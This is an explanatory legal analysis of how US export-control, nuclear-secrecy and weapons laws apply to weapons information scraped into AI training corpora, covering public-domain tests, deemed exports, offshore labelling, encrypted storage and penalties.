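# Export-control and nuclear-secrecy law applied to weapons information in AI training data

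## Which laws restrict weapons information, and where do they meet a training corpus?

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by finding patterns in an enormous body of text, its training corpus. Developers scrape most of that text from the web, which contains a lot of information about weapons, including histories, patents, engineering papers, declassified government reports, and occasionally a document posted without authorization. American law restricted this kind of technical information long before anyone trained a model on it. The oldest relevant statute dates from 1917 and the newest from 2018, and their drafters were mostly thinking of spies, engineers who send drawings abroad, and companies that ship parts.

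Export control is the broadest of these bodies of law. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defence article such as a missile. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, usually a civilian product with military uses. Other exporting countries use similar control lists, which many of them negotiate in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods.

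The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created unless the government declassifies it. Energy Department rules also restrict some sensitive but unclassified government material, known as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), and a separate set of rules, Part 810, governs help to foreign nuclear programmes. The government classifies its other secrets under an executive order and prosecutes leaks of them mainly under the Espionage Act of 1917. The biological and chemical weapons conventions are treaties between governments, which Congress has implemented through criminal laws that apply to individuals and companies.

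None of these laws contains a rule about training data. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) writes that how multilateral export-control standards apply to training data is open to interpretation, and that many states are themselves unclear about it. A developer therefore has to work out which of the acts regulated by these older laws matches each thing it does to a text.

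### From the crawler to the answer

The first step is scraping, in which a crawler downloads copies of web pages. In legal terms, this is receipt. Export-control law rarely applies here, because a company in the United States that takes in a document has not sent it anywhere. The ITAR's controls "apply to the export of technical data" (eCFR) and exclude information in the public domain. The Atomic Energy Act does punish acquiring Restricted Data, but only if the person acts with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation. Collecting weapons papers as part of a broad, indiscriminate crawl is weak evidence of that intent.

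The developer then stores the text, which is possession. Where it stores the text matters just as much. If the text is controlled, sending a copy from a data centre in Virginia to one in another country is an export, since digital transmission counts in the same way as shipment. Both the ITAR and the EAR exempt certain transfers of unclassified data under end-to-end encryption. This helps with backups, but much less with a training cluster abroad, because the text must be decrypted there for training.

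In the next stage, curation, staff and contractors sort the corpus, remove duplicates and junk, and label examples. A person is most likely to read a controlled document at this stage. The law firm Steptoe's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024) points out that data labelers often work outside the United States, so giving them the files may be an export. Even inside the country, showing controlled information to a foreign colleague, which the law calls a "release", can count as an export (a "deemed export").

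The usual legal verbs (export, release, communicate) don't describe training itself very well. The program processes the text and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model will later write, but nobody receives any information. Training could still involve an export if the developer moves the corpus to a foreign cluster, but the regulated act would then be the move rather than the learning.

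Controls on technology apply only to information "required" to reach the controlled performance of a particular item. Brockmann argues that raw data enables little by itself, but that cleaning, labelling and structuring it give it a purpose. On that reasoning, a small dataset that an arms maker has prepared for a guidance system looks far more like controlled technology than a general scrape does, even if some of the same documents are in both. His argument concerns how to classify a whole dataset, though, so it would not exempt a controlled blueprint just because it sat among a billion harmless pages.

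After training, the developer may publish the weights or send them to a partner. Whether that exports the information in the corpus depends on whether weights can count as containing it, which is unsettled. Existing export-control terms fit a model's answers more easily, because a model that gives a user abroad a controlled design has sent technical information across a border. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published by Just Security, argues that the exporter in such a case is most plausibly the company that built and deployed the model. It also notes that neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance on the point.

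### The regimes and their penalties

Agencies normally adjust their maximum civil penalties for inflation every year, but the 2025 figures still apply because there was no 2026 adjustment. A government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula needs, so the director of the Office of Management and Budget, Vought (2026), told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 levels. The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025) sets the ITAR and chemical-weapons amounts, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) sets the nuclear ones. The EAR figure appears in a law firm's summary, Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce,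 and DOE*.

The Arms Export Control Act sets the prison terms for violating the ITAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets those for the EAR, and sections 222 to 225 of the Atomic Energy Act set those for the nuclear rules. In the federal criminal code, section 793 sets the terms for offenses involving classified information, section 229A for chemical weapons, and section 175 for biological weapons.

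| Regime | Agency | What it covers | Main act forbidden | Mental state | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR | State Department | Technical data on defence articles | Export or transfer without authorisation | Civil: none. Criminal: wilful | Civil: $1,271,078 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: 20 years and $1m |
| EAR | Commerce Department | Technology for controlled items, mostly civilian goods with military uses | Export, re-export or transfer without a required licence | Civil: generally none. Criminal: wilful | Civil: $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: 20 years and $1m |
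| Restricted Data | Energy Department; Justice Department prosecutes | Nuclear weapons, production of nuclear materials and their use for energy | Communicating it; acquiring it | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation; for communication, reason to believe that this will result is enough | Life; 10 years on "reason to believe" |
| UCNI | Energy Department | Sensitive unclassified government information on nuclear facilities, materials and weapons | Unauthorised dissemination | Civil: none. Criminal: wilful | Civil: $337,966. Criminal: 2 years, or 20 with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation |
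| Part 810 | Energy Department, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Nuclear technology and assistance | Transfer to a foreign programme without authorisation | Civil: none. Criminal: wilful | Civil: $127,973 for each day. Criminal: 10 years, or life with intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation |
| Classified national security information | The agency that classified it; Justice Department prosecutes | Government secrets; the Espionage Act's own term is information "relating to the national defense" | Communicating it to someone not entitled to it; keeping it | Wilful, for the main offences | 10 years. Civil, for Energy Department contractors: $187,668 |
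| Chemical Weapons Convention | Justice Department; State and Commerce Departments for inspections and records | Chemical weapons, with no category of restricted text | Making, acquiring, transferring, possessing or using a weapon, or assisting someone who does | Knowing | Any term of years; life or death if someone dies. Civil, for inspection offences: $48,119 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Justice Department | Biological agents, toxins and delivery systems for use as weapons | Making, acquiring, transferring or possessing them, or helping a foreign state to do so | Knowing | Life |

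The maximum penalties under the EAR and ITAR can rise to twice the value of the transaction, which is how the very large penalties arise. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress of a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over chip-making equipment and described the sum as a statutory maximum, which implies transactions worth about $126 million. A scraped document has no price, so the fixed amount per violation would probably apply to a corpus. The penalty statute does not settle how to count violations, so the total would depend on whether an agency counted one for each document, each labeller or each download.

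Under Part 810, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that left controlled nuclear technology open to an unauthorised foreign recipient for thirty days could therefore face about $3.8 million in penalties.

The maximum civil penalty under the EAR may also rise. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) announced a bill that would raise the base maximum from $300,000 to $1.2 million per violation, and the alternative maximum from twice the transaction's value to four times. The U.S. Senate bill *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (June 2026) also sought higher civil penalties.

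The Commerce Department can also bar a violator from exporting any controlled items, which may hurt a company that sells access to a model worldwide more than a fine would.

### Transfer rules and possession rules

Most of the table's entries on information are transfer rules, which make it an offence to transfer information to someone who may not have it. Access controls can satisfy these rules. A developer could keep a controlled engineering manual on a server in Texas for years and commit no export violation if it gave only American staff access to the manual. Under a possession rule, having the document is itself the offence, so the developer would have to remove it from the corpus and either destroy it or hand it over.

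Of the laws in the table, the Espionage Act has the clearest rule against possessing information. It punishes anyone who has national defence information without authorisation and wilfully retains it. The weapons conventions also led to possession offences, but these cover weapons and agents, not text files.

Two provisions of export law come close to banning possession. One, in the ITAR, makes it unlawful to possess a defence article, a term that includes technical data, but only "with intent to export or transfer" it illegally, according to the copy on the legal-text site Lexaris. In effect, this provision restricts transfer but applies before the transfer happens.

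The EAR's version deserves more attention from developers than it seems to get. Under *§ 4819. Penalties*, the U.S. Code's penalty section for the 2018 Act, no one may "store" or "use" an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. "Item" includes technology. If a curator recognises a file as controlled technology that somebody exported illegally, and the file is still subject to the EAR despite being online, keeping it would be a problem even if the developer never shared it. Training on it arguably would be too, since training on a file is a way of using it in the ordinary sense of the word. No agency has said that it reads the provision this way.

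The provision also gives developers a reason not to inspect their training corpora, because a developer that never looks won't learn of any violations. The EAR weaken this incentive somewhat by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from wilful avoidance of the facts. Still, failing to read several billion web pages is very different from avoiding the facts about one suspicious file.

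### Liability with and without knowledge

The knowledge requirement in the storage rule is an exception. Civil liability for an ordinary unlicensed export is strict, so the Commerce Department has to prove that the controlled information went to someone who needed a licence, but not that the company knew or intended this. Section 4819 lets the department fine a person "for each violation" and sets no general requirement of knowledge or intent. The leading case, *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), predates that statute. In it, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the department could impose civil sanctions under the previous export law on a strict-liability basis.

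Export-control enforcement also covers information. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 Million Penalty, Compliance Measures Imposed for Export Violations* reports a State Department settlement over 116 violations, including unauthorised exports of technical data to China. The company agreed to a $36 million penalty even though it had reported all of the alleged violations itself and cooperated fully.

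To convict someone of violating the ITAR or the EAR, prosecutors must prove scienter (knowledge or intent), and under both the standard is that the person acted "willfully". John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on plasma technology for military drones under an Air Force contract and let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with the technical data. The university's export-control officer had warned him. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years. The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2011, holding that the government had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the State Department's list of defence articles.

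A developer that scraped the web in bulk without knowing that the corpus contained a controlled document is therefore unlikely to be criminally prosecuted under the export laws. It is more exposed to civil liability, because if a contractor abroad opened the document, ignorance would be no defence to the violation itself. Just Security applies the same reasoning to the finished model, arguing that a developer is not automatically absolved when a user tricks the model into producing controlled information.

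Fault does matter when the agency sets the size of the penalty. The U.S. Code lets Commerce consider the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and its record of cooperation. Steptoe notes that some regimes that affect AI explicitly make a sound compliance programme a factor in enforcement decisions. The firm lists curating training data among the steps that can reduce the risk of controlled outputs. A developer that filtered its corpus but missed something would still be liable for an unlicensed export, but it would have a better case for a small penalty.

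## Does text scraped from the public web escape export control?

Most text scraped from the public web escapes export control, but this is less certain for text about weapons than for text about civilian technology. A document is outside export control if it is too general to count as controlled information or if it is already public as the regulations define it. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a posting on the open web is public. The State Department's rules list the ways information can become public, and posting on the web isn't one of them, so a detailed document about a missile may stay controlled even if anyone can read it online.

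### How specific a document has to be

The ITAR definition of *technical data*, in section 120.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers information required to design, develop, make, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article. It also covers classified information about defence articles, software directly related to them, and anything under an invention secrecy order, which the government uses to keep a patent application secret.

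The same section excludes from technical data general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, general system descriptions, and basic marketing information on what a defence article does. An encyclopaedia entry outlining how a cruise missile works, a physics textbook and a manufacturer's brochure are therefore all outside the ITAR, wherever they appeared.

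The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines technology in the EAR as information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. It can take any form, including tables, formulae, manuals and conversation. The definition is broad enough to cover unpublished instructions for repairing a washing machine. But an export that is subject to the EAR doesn't necessarily need a licence, and the stricter licensing rules mostly concern items on the Commerce Control List. Technology is on that list only if it is "required" for a listed item.

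BIS limits "required" technology to the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level. In its example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production techniques A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400. Only D and E are required technology, even if nobody could build the product without A, B and C.

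Under this test, most technical writing in a web corpus is not export-controlled. A page on machining metal or tuning a control loop may describe a step in making a weapon, but the same step is used to make thousands of other products.

The test covers much more technology when the control list gives no performance figure. The list describes some military aircraft only as designed "for military use". BIS explains that any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use then counts as required, "regardless of significance". A page about a minor fitting could therefore be controlled even if a sophisticated paper on aerodynamics is not. The ITAR definition also uses the word "required", but doesn't include this explanation.

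A dataset is harder to classify than a document. Brockmann's SIPRI analysis argues that curation gives raw data a purpose, and suggests using signs of that purpose as evidence for classification. An exporter would examine how the curator selected, labelled, reduced and augmented the data, and judge how far those choices enable the performance listed for a controlled item.

In a brief parenthesis, Brockmann makes an exception for learning methods that use large sets of unlabelled data. Developers do most of a language model's training this way, by having it predict what comes next in raw text. Someone applying his indicators would find little in a general scrape, but more in the small sets that developers prepare afterwards, for instance to teach a model to answer engineering questions.

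He also concedes that the method cannot replace the traditional assessment of each item. Data prepared for wide use can still end up in a weapon, and he writes that controlling every transfer of such data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The purpose of a dataset can also only be indirect evidence, because the "required" test depends on what the information enables, regardless of why someone gathered it.

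### Two definitions of "public"

Information specific enough to control may still be exempt because it is public. The ITAR exemption is 22 CFR 120.34 (*Public domain*), which is unrelated to the copyright term. The EAR exemption is mainly 15 CFR 734.7 (*Published*). BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* adds separate exemptions for research, patents, teaching and printed books.

| Route to the public | ITAR | EAR |
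|---|---|---|
| General test | Published and generally accessible through one of eight listed channels | Available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination; the listed channels are examples |
| Bookshops and newsstands | Yes | Not listed in 734.7, but printed books and periodicals are exempt separately |
| Subscriptions open to anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Second-class mail | Yes | Not listed |
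| Public libraries | Yes | Yes, along with "other public collections" |
| Patents | Yes | Yes, unless under a secrecy order |
| Open conferences | Only in the United States | Anywhere |
| Open websites | Not listed; unlimited release "in any form" counts only after the responsible government agency approves it | Yes, by name |
| Manuscripts sent to editors and reviewers | Not listed | Yes, if the author intends publication |
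| Fundamental research | At accredited US universities | At any institution, if the researchers intend to publish and are free to |
| Teaching | General principles commonly taught | Instruction in catalogue courses and their laboratories |
| Exceptions for material already online | None | Some encryption software; firearm-production files |

The EAR introduces its list of channels with "such as", so a new way of reaching the public can qualify without an amendment. The ITAR list does not include those words. The Just Security article on model outputs points out that information can therefore meet the EAR's broader test but fail the ITAR's.

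Suppose a retired mechanic posts detailed notes on repairing a component on his personal website, with no password and no fee. The notes are published under the EAR test as soon as the page goes live, but they are not in the public domain under the ITAR test, because he has not sold them in a bookshop, placed them in a library, patented anything or spoken at a conference, and no agency has approved the release.

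Only one of the two tests applies to notes about a given component, depending on which department controls it. Parts of the same machine can fall under different tests. BIS explains that technology for a component on the Commerce list stays under Commerce even when the component goes into a military aircraft on the State Department's list. The mechanic could therefore write one page about two parts of an aircraft and free the information about only one of them from control.

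Both exemptions apply to information, not to a particular copy of it. If a public library holds the same repair manual, the information is in the public domain and the scan on the website is exempt too. But a developer can't tell from the scrape whether a library ever held the manual, because the crawler collects only a web address and some text.

Some guides treat posting on the web as a way to put information in the public domain under ITAR. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* entry includes websites that the public can reach without access controls, a phrase that is not in the rule. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* page is more careful and notes that the two regimes differ in how information can become public. A lawyer could defend the University of Washington's reading by arguing that an open website is a modern library,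 since the rule covers libraries "from which the public can obtain documents". That argument fits a web archive or a paper repository fairly well and the mechanic's home page less well, but the State Department has not written it into the rule.

The EAR test for published information requires that it be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This phrase more plausibly refers to limits on who may receive the information, such as a forum's vetting of its members, than to bans on copying. Read literally, it would exclude the many websites whose terms of use forbid copying. But the regulation lists subscriptions and libraries as routes to publication, and journals and library books are also under copyright. Information behind a paywall can still count as published if anyone can pay for access.

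### Research papers

A web corpus contains many scientific papers, and the research exemptions were meant to keep most of them out of export control. The ITAR version covers basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, if the research is done at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A university loses the exemption if the US government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply, or if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publishing the results.

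The EAR version does not restrict the type or location of the institution, so a company laboratory or a German university can qualify. The researchers must be free to publish and must intend to. The exemption still applies if a sponsor reviews the paper first to protect patents or catch its own proprietary information, or if a federal laboratory uses its normal release procedure. If the institution later decides to keep the results to itself, they become subject to the EAR. The exemption covers only what the research produces, not controlled technology given to the researchers for the work.

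The EAR research clause adds little for scraped text, because a paper on an open website is already published under 734.7. The ITAR clause matters more. It probably covers a preprint from a Californian university on a subject close to missile guidance, but an identical preprint from a defence contractor would have to qualify another way, such as through a journal open to any subscriber or a conference in the United States. Many contractor papers eventually do. The weakest case is a contractor's paper that appeared only on the company's website and that no agency approved.

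### Files that stay controlled after posting

Section 734.7(c) excludes a narrow class of files from the published exemption. The exclusion covers software or technology for producing certain controlled firearms, or their frames or receivers, that someone has posted online in a format ready for use in a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer. The regulation's examples are AMF, a 3D-printing format, and G-code, a language of machine-tool instructions. Commerce added the clause in 2020, amid litigation over posting such files online.

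All of those conditions must hold. A news story or forum argument about printed guns is not ready to go into any machine, so it still counts as published. A production file stays subject to the EAR no matter how many sites carry it. As with most items, the EAR restricts transferring the file, not having it.

This could affect a language model's corpus because G-code is plain text, and developers scrape many public code repositories. G-code is easier to find than most controlled material because its format is easy to detect, but the great majority of G-code files make harmless objects, so the developer would still have to work out what each file produces. Training software also tends to cut documents into pieces, and a developer could argue that a fragment is no longer ready for a machine. That argument would not cover the original download, which the developer usually keeps whole.

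A similar exception applies to encryption. Published encryption software in one category of the control list stays subject to the EAR unless it meets certain further conditions. For example, a printed book containing encryption source code is exempt, but the same code on a disk is not automatically exempt. Developers who scrape code will probably encounter this exception more often than the other one, though it has little to do with weapons.

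### Text that someone posted without permission

Suppose an employee of a defence contractor uploads a controlled but unclassified maintenance manual without permission, and a crawler copies it a week later. The employee has probably made an illegal export. Whether the manual is still controlled when the crawler reaches it is a separate question. (Leaked classified documents raise further problems under other laws.)

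The State Department addressed this question in a proposed rule of 3 June 2015. The draft would have replaced the ITAR's list of channels with a general test much like the EAR's, but technical data would not have been in the public domain if it had been released without authorisation from State, the Defense Department's security review office or another official with the necessary authority. The draft would also have made it a violation to export or republish such data while knowing that nobody had authorised its release. A developer that recognised a leaked manual in its corpus and sent it to a foreign data centre would have fitted that description well.

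The State Department said the approval requirement clarified existing law, but critics saw it as a large new burden. The Export Law Blog wrote that the drafters seemed to think the internet was only for children posting tweets and selfies.

The proposal stalled, and State left "public domain" out of its 2016 rule. Commerce had published its own draft on the same day as the proposal, and in June 2016 it finalised the version of 734.7 that names internet posting. In the accompanying notice, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS acknowledged that the two departments' new rules dealt with only some of the terms they needed to harmonise. State later moved the definition of "public domain" to its present number in the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), an interim rule that reorganised that part of the ITAR, but did not revive the approval requirement.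 The definition's eight channels match those in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), which is why they still include second-class mail.

Abandoning the text did not settle the dispute, because State had claimed that approval was already necessary. The best argument against State is that only one channel on the list, unlimited release in any form, mentions government approval, and those words would be redundant if every channel required it. State's position is also arguably unfair to readers, who cannot tell whether the author of a document they find in a bookshop had permission, and so would find the rule hard to obey. Controlling information that everyone already has also achieves little.

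The State Department's argument is that publishing controlled data to the world is itself an export, and exports need authorisation. If an illegal posting freed the information, anyone could end the controls on a document by posting it illegally. Further copies may also do more harm. A manual that has been on an obscure forum for a week is accessible, but a foreign arms maker may not have found it, and more copies make it more likely that one will.

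Under the ITAR, a manual that exists only on a website fails the literal test for public-domain information, whoever posted it, because a website is not a listed channel. Authority to publish becomes decisive only if the leaked text has also reached a library, a bookshop or another listed outlet.

Under the EAR, an unauthorised posting has a better chance of ending the control. The test concerns whether the public can get the information, and Commerce named internet posting as a way to publish without requiring approval, while State proposed an approval requirement in the same round of rule-writing. The counter-argument, again based on the phrase about further dissemination, is that a manual stamped as proprietary still carries its owner's restrictions after a thief uploads it. That is a reasonable argument, but it would leave the public guessing about the origin of every technical file online.

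The EAR also bans knowingly storing or using illegally exported items. The ban covers only items subject to the EAR, so it would not apply to a leaked manual if posting it online had removed it from EAR control. A cautious developer would delete a manual it recognised as leaked, since one document adds almost nothing to a training run.

### Whether public pieces can add up to controlled information

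The analysis so far has considered documents individually, but a corpus combines them. A thousand public papers, each harmless alone, might together explain how to build something that no single paper explains.

The Just Security article argues that combining public information can create controlled information. It discusses models' answers, where the question of whether a model produces something new is sharpest, but the same reasoning applies to a compiled dataset. The definitions of technical data and technology depend on what information enables, regardless of who or what produced it. A structured guide to making a controlled item could meet them even if every sentence in it came from a public source, because nobody had published the guide itself. The selection may be the valuable part, because an engineer who knows which twelve papers out of a million matter, and in what order, has information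 that isn't in any of them.

Steptoe also asks whether BIS might treat a new presentation or compilation of public data as controlled technology if it differed enough from its sources, even if a person could have put the same thing together. The firm concludes that this would seemingly go well beyond existing BIS guidance and be difficult to administer.

The text of the regulations mostly supports Steptoe's position. In BIS's 400 MHz example, the uncontrolled techniques don't become controlled when a manufacturer combines them with the controlled ones, because "required" covers only the portion of the technology responsible for reaching the controlled performance level. In classification law, by contrast, the executive order on national security information expressly lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new. Neither the ITAR nor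 the EAR definition has an equivalent clause, though the drafters of both would have known about the idea.

The EAR's rule about mixtures covers controlled material diluted in a larger whole, not public material becoming controlled through concentration. Under this rule, foreign technology that incorporates controlled American technology can fall outside the EAR if the American part is worth no more than 25 per cent of the total, or 10 per cent for a few destinations, and the company first files a report. Steptoe notes that training data would be hard to value in any case.

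The compilation theory is therefore weak for a general scrape, because nobody has selected the documents for a weapons purpose and the useful ones are scattered among billions of others. It is stronger for a small, ordered collection that amounts to a manual. Developers who try to be careful may build something close to this. A program that detects weapons documents needs examples to learn from, and those examples form a concentrated file of the texts the developer wants to remove. On Brockmann's approach, the file's purpose would count in the developer's favour, but its contents might not. They would be a particular concern if they included expert notes on which documents matter and why, because those notes would be new and unpublished.

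Commerce can also regulate deliberate compilation without broadening the definition of technology. The EAR cover not only items but also certain activities of US persons, including those related to the proliferation of nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Someone who knowingly assembled public papers for a foreign missile programme could be liable for that help, even if every paper could be freely exported. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* similarly warns that, under sanctions, sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence.

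## Who may handle controlled text during curation and labelling?

Inside the United States, a developer may show controlled but unclassified text to American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Showing it to any other foreign national counts as an export to that person's country and may require a licence. The exemptions for public information cover most of a web corpus, but staff who search a corpus for weapons information are looking for the text those exemptions don't cover.

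### What counts as a release

The legal event is a "release", which BIS defines as either a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals controlled technology, or an oral or written exchange of the technology with a foreign person. This includes a foreign person reading a colleague's controlled document over their shoulder or hearing someone explain it in a meeting. The ITAR definition, in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56*, includes both kinds of release and adds two that concern decryption.

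Suppose an engineer from India runs a script that removes duplicates from ten billion pages. The script processes any controlled text in the corpus, but she learns nothing from it, so there is no release. If the script fails on a file that contains a controlled manual and she opens it to find out why, that is a release. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* likewise explains that a staff member's foreign nationality alone does not create a deemed export, because the rule depends on what information the person receives.

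The law is less clear when a foreign labeller has permission to open a controlled file but never does. The EAR definition of "release" requires an inspection or an exchange, so an unopened file on a shared drive has arguably not been released. When the State Department revised its own definitions in 2016, it similarly wrote that theoretical or potential access is not a release, but that whoever provided the access becomes the exporter if a foreign person uses it.

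State later added rules on "access information", which includes decryption keys, network access codes and passwords, according to CustomsMobile. Using access information to "cause or enable" a foreign person to view or possess unencrypted technical data is now a release. A developer that gives a foreign employee the password to an encrypted folder of ITAR data may therefore need authorisation even if the employee never logs in. The EAR requires authorisation only if the person handing over the password knows that an unauthorised release will result.

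### Who is a foreign person

The definition in eCFR's *§ 120.63 Foreign person* covers individuals who are neither lawful permanent residents nor "protected individuals", a category from immigration law that includes citizens, refugees and people with asylum. The regulation joins the two conditions with "or", which, read literally, would make every American citizen a foreign person. The EAR definition is much the same. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that students, researchers and business visitors are covered unless they have one of these statuses.

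Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that lawful immigration status does not remove the risk of a deemed export. That is true of an engineer on a work visa but not of one with a green card.

The EAR and the ITAR also define nationality differently. The EAR use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. A Haitian who later becomes a Canadian citizen, an example given by the law firm WSGR, is therefore Canadian under the EAR but both Haitian and Canadian under the ITAR. In 2022 the State Department proposed to stop counting former citizenships, but the copy of the ITAR on Lexaris still counts them.

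| Person reading controlled text in the United States | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen who is also a Chinese citizen | No export | No export |
| Iranian citizen with a green card | No export | No export |
| Refugee | No export | No export |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa, formerly Haitian | Export to Canada | Export to Canada and Haiti |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, more recently a permanent resident of Germany | Export to Germany | Export to China and Germany |

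The difference could decide whether the engineer in the last row can do the job. Many kinds of EAR technology can go to Germany without a licence, but the ITAR require one for disclosing technical data to any foreign person unless an exemption applies (eCFR). The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China.

If someone's status under the EAR is uncertain, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* advises employers to ask the bureau, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

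A developer that sponsors foreign staff has to consider all this before they start. New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains that the petition for certain work visas, Form I-129, requires the employer to certify whether the worker will need an export licence for the technology they receive. An employer might correctly answer no for someone hired to speed up training code. If it later moved that person to a team reviewing weapons documents, it would have to look at the question again. (Part 810 has separate rules on giving nuclear technology to foreign staff.)

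### Labelling abroad

Some training methods require labelled examples, such as documents that a person has marked as dangerous or harmless. Steptoe warns that labelling data offshore can be an export, as can giving employees, contractors or research partners abroad access to the training set.

Showing controlled text to a labeller abroad is an export even if the files stay on an American server, because the text still has to reach the labeller's screen. Both regimes exempt transfers to US persons, but this exemption applies only inside the United States. Sending a controlled file to an American in Berlin is therefore still an export, although a separate exemption may cover a company's own employees.

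The labelling firm may also employ people from several countries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a firm in country A employs someone from country B who needs controlled American technology for the job. Before sharing it, the firm must get any licence it would need to send the technology to country B. The EAR waive this requirement in several situations, but some of the waivers cover only a "permanent and regular employee", and a freelancer paid by the task would be hard to describe as one.

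Under the ITAR, showing technical data to a worker from the firm's own country is also regulated, as a retransfer. WSGR notes that European or local human rights law may prohibit a European contractor from asking workers their nationality.

Most offshore labelling carries little export-control risk. A contractor in Nairobi can sort spam or rate summaries of news stories without seeing anything controlled. The risk rises when a developer sends abroad documents it selected because they seem to explain how weapons work. Many of those will be published papers that anyone may export, but the developer would have to establish this before sending them. It could instead have a program label them on computers in the United States, since software does not count as a foreign person, but someone would still have to read the documents the program got wrong.

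### Encrypted storage

Developers usually keep a corpus in cloud storage, which may spread copies across data centres in several countries. The encryption exemptions in the EAR and the ITAR cover this kind of storage if the data meets certain conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- It has end-to-end encryption.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is comparably strong.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country on a restricted list.

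The ITAR version, in eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, also does not cover data sent from a restricted country or intentionally sent to a person in one. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone else authorized to receive the data.

Under both regimes, end-to-end encryption means that the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, and that no third party has the means to decrypt it. Ordinary cloud storage may not qualify, because the provider often manages the keys. A developer relying on the exemption would have to encrypt the files itself and keep the keys.

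If those conditions hold, a foreign administrator who can reach the encrypted files has not received controlled information. But labellers have to read the text, and the exemption no longer applies once someone decrypts a document for a foreign reader. The National Law Review warns of strict liability for releasing technical data to an unauthorised foreign person this way. Under the ITAR, using a key to decrypt technical data outside the United States also counts as a release, even if no foreigner reads it, so an American engineer who decrypted an ITAR file on a server in Ireland would need an exemption or a licence.

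According to Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects*, Canadian government guidance published in November 2025 treats technology as disclosed if storing it abroad creates a "reasonable possibility" that someone there could examine it. This standard requires more than a mere possibility but less than a likelihood. An unencrypted backup on a foreign server can meet it if foreign administrators have access to the backup. A developer with staff in Canada and the United States could therefore leave a file unopened and make no export under the EAR, but still make a transfer under Canadian law.

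### The people who build the filter

A filter's training examples create a deemed-export risk because people have to read them. Suppose 5,000 of the ten billion pages contain controlled text. If the developer does nothing, its staff will probably never read any of them. To build a filter, the developer searches for those pages and copies them into one folder, which becomes the most sensitive text it has. Several specialists then spend their working days reading the pages and marking which are dangerous.

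So a careful developer may be more likely to make an illegal release during curation than a careless one.

Specialists may also write new material, such as a question a weapons engineer might ask and the details a model should refuse to give. Nobody has published that text, so the exemption for published information doesn't cover it. If an example is specific enough to count as controlled technology, showing it to a foreign colleague is a release. A foreign specialist who writes only from his own knowledge has received nothing from the company. But if an American reviewer uses controlled information to correct his draft, the correction is a written exchange with a foreign person.

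This is a poor reason not to filter. Steptoe points out that leaving controlled text in the corpus makes controlled answers more likely, and a developer has far less control over who reads a public model's answers than over who opens a folder. The developer can also reduce the exposure by showing reviewers a title and a few lines instead of a whole document. It could delete the examples once the filter works, but it would then have trouble checking or retraining the filter.

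### Technology control plans

Companies and universities that handle controlled information usually write a technology control plan, an internal document that sets out who may see the information and how the organisation keeps it from everyone else. A Just Security article recommends such plans for AI developers whose foreign staff use unreleased models, which may have fewer safeguards than public ones. (An order of June 2026 also covered a developer's foreign employees.) The article lists these parts of a plan: logs of how staff use the models, personnel screening, digital and physical security, export-control training, and regular audits.

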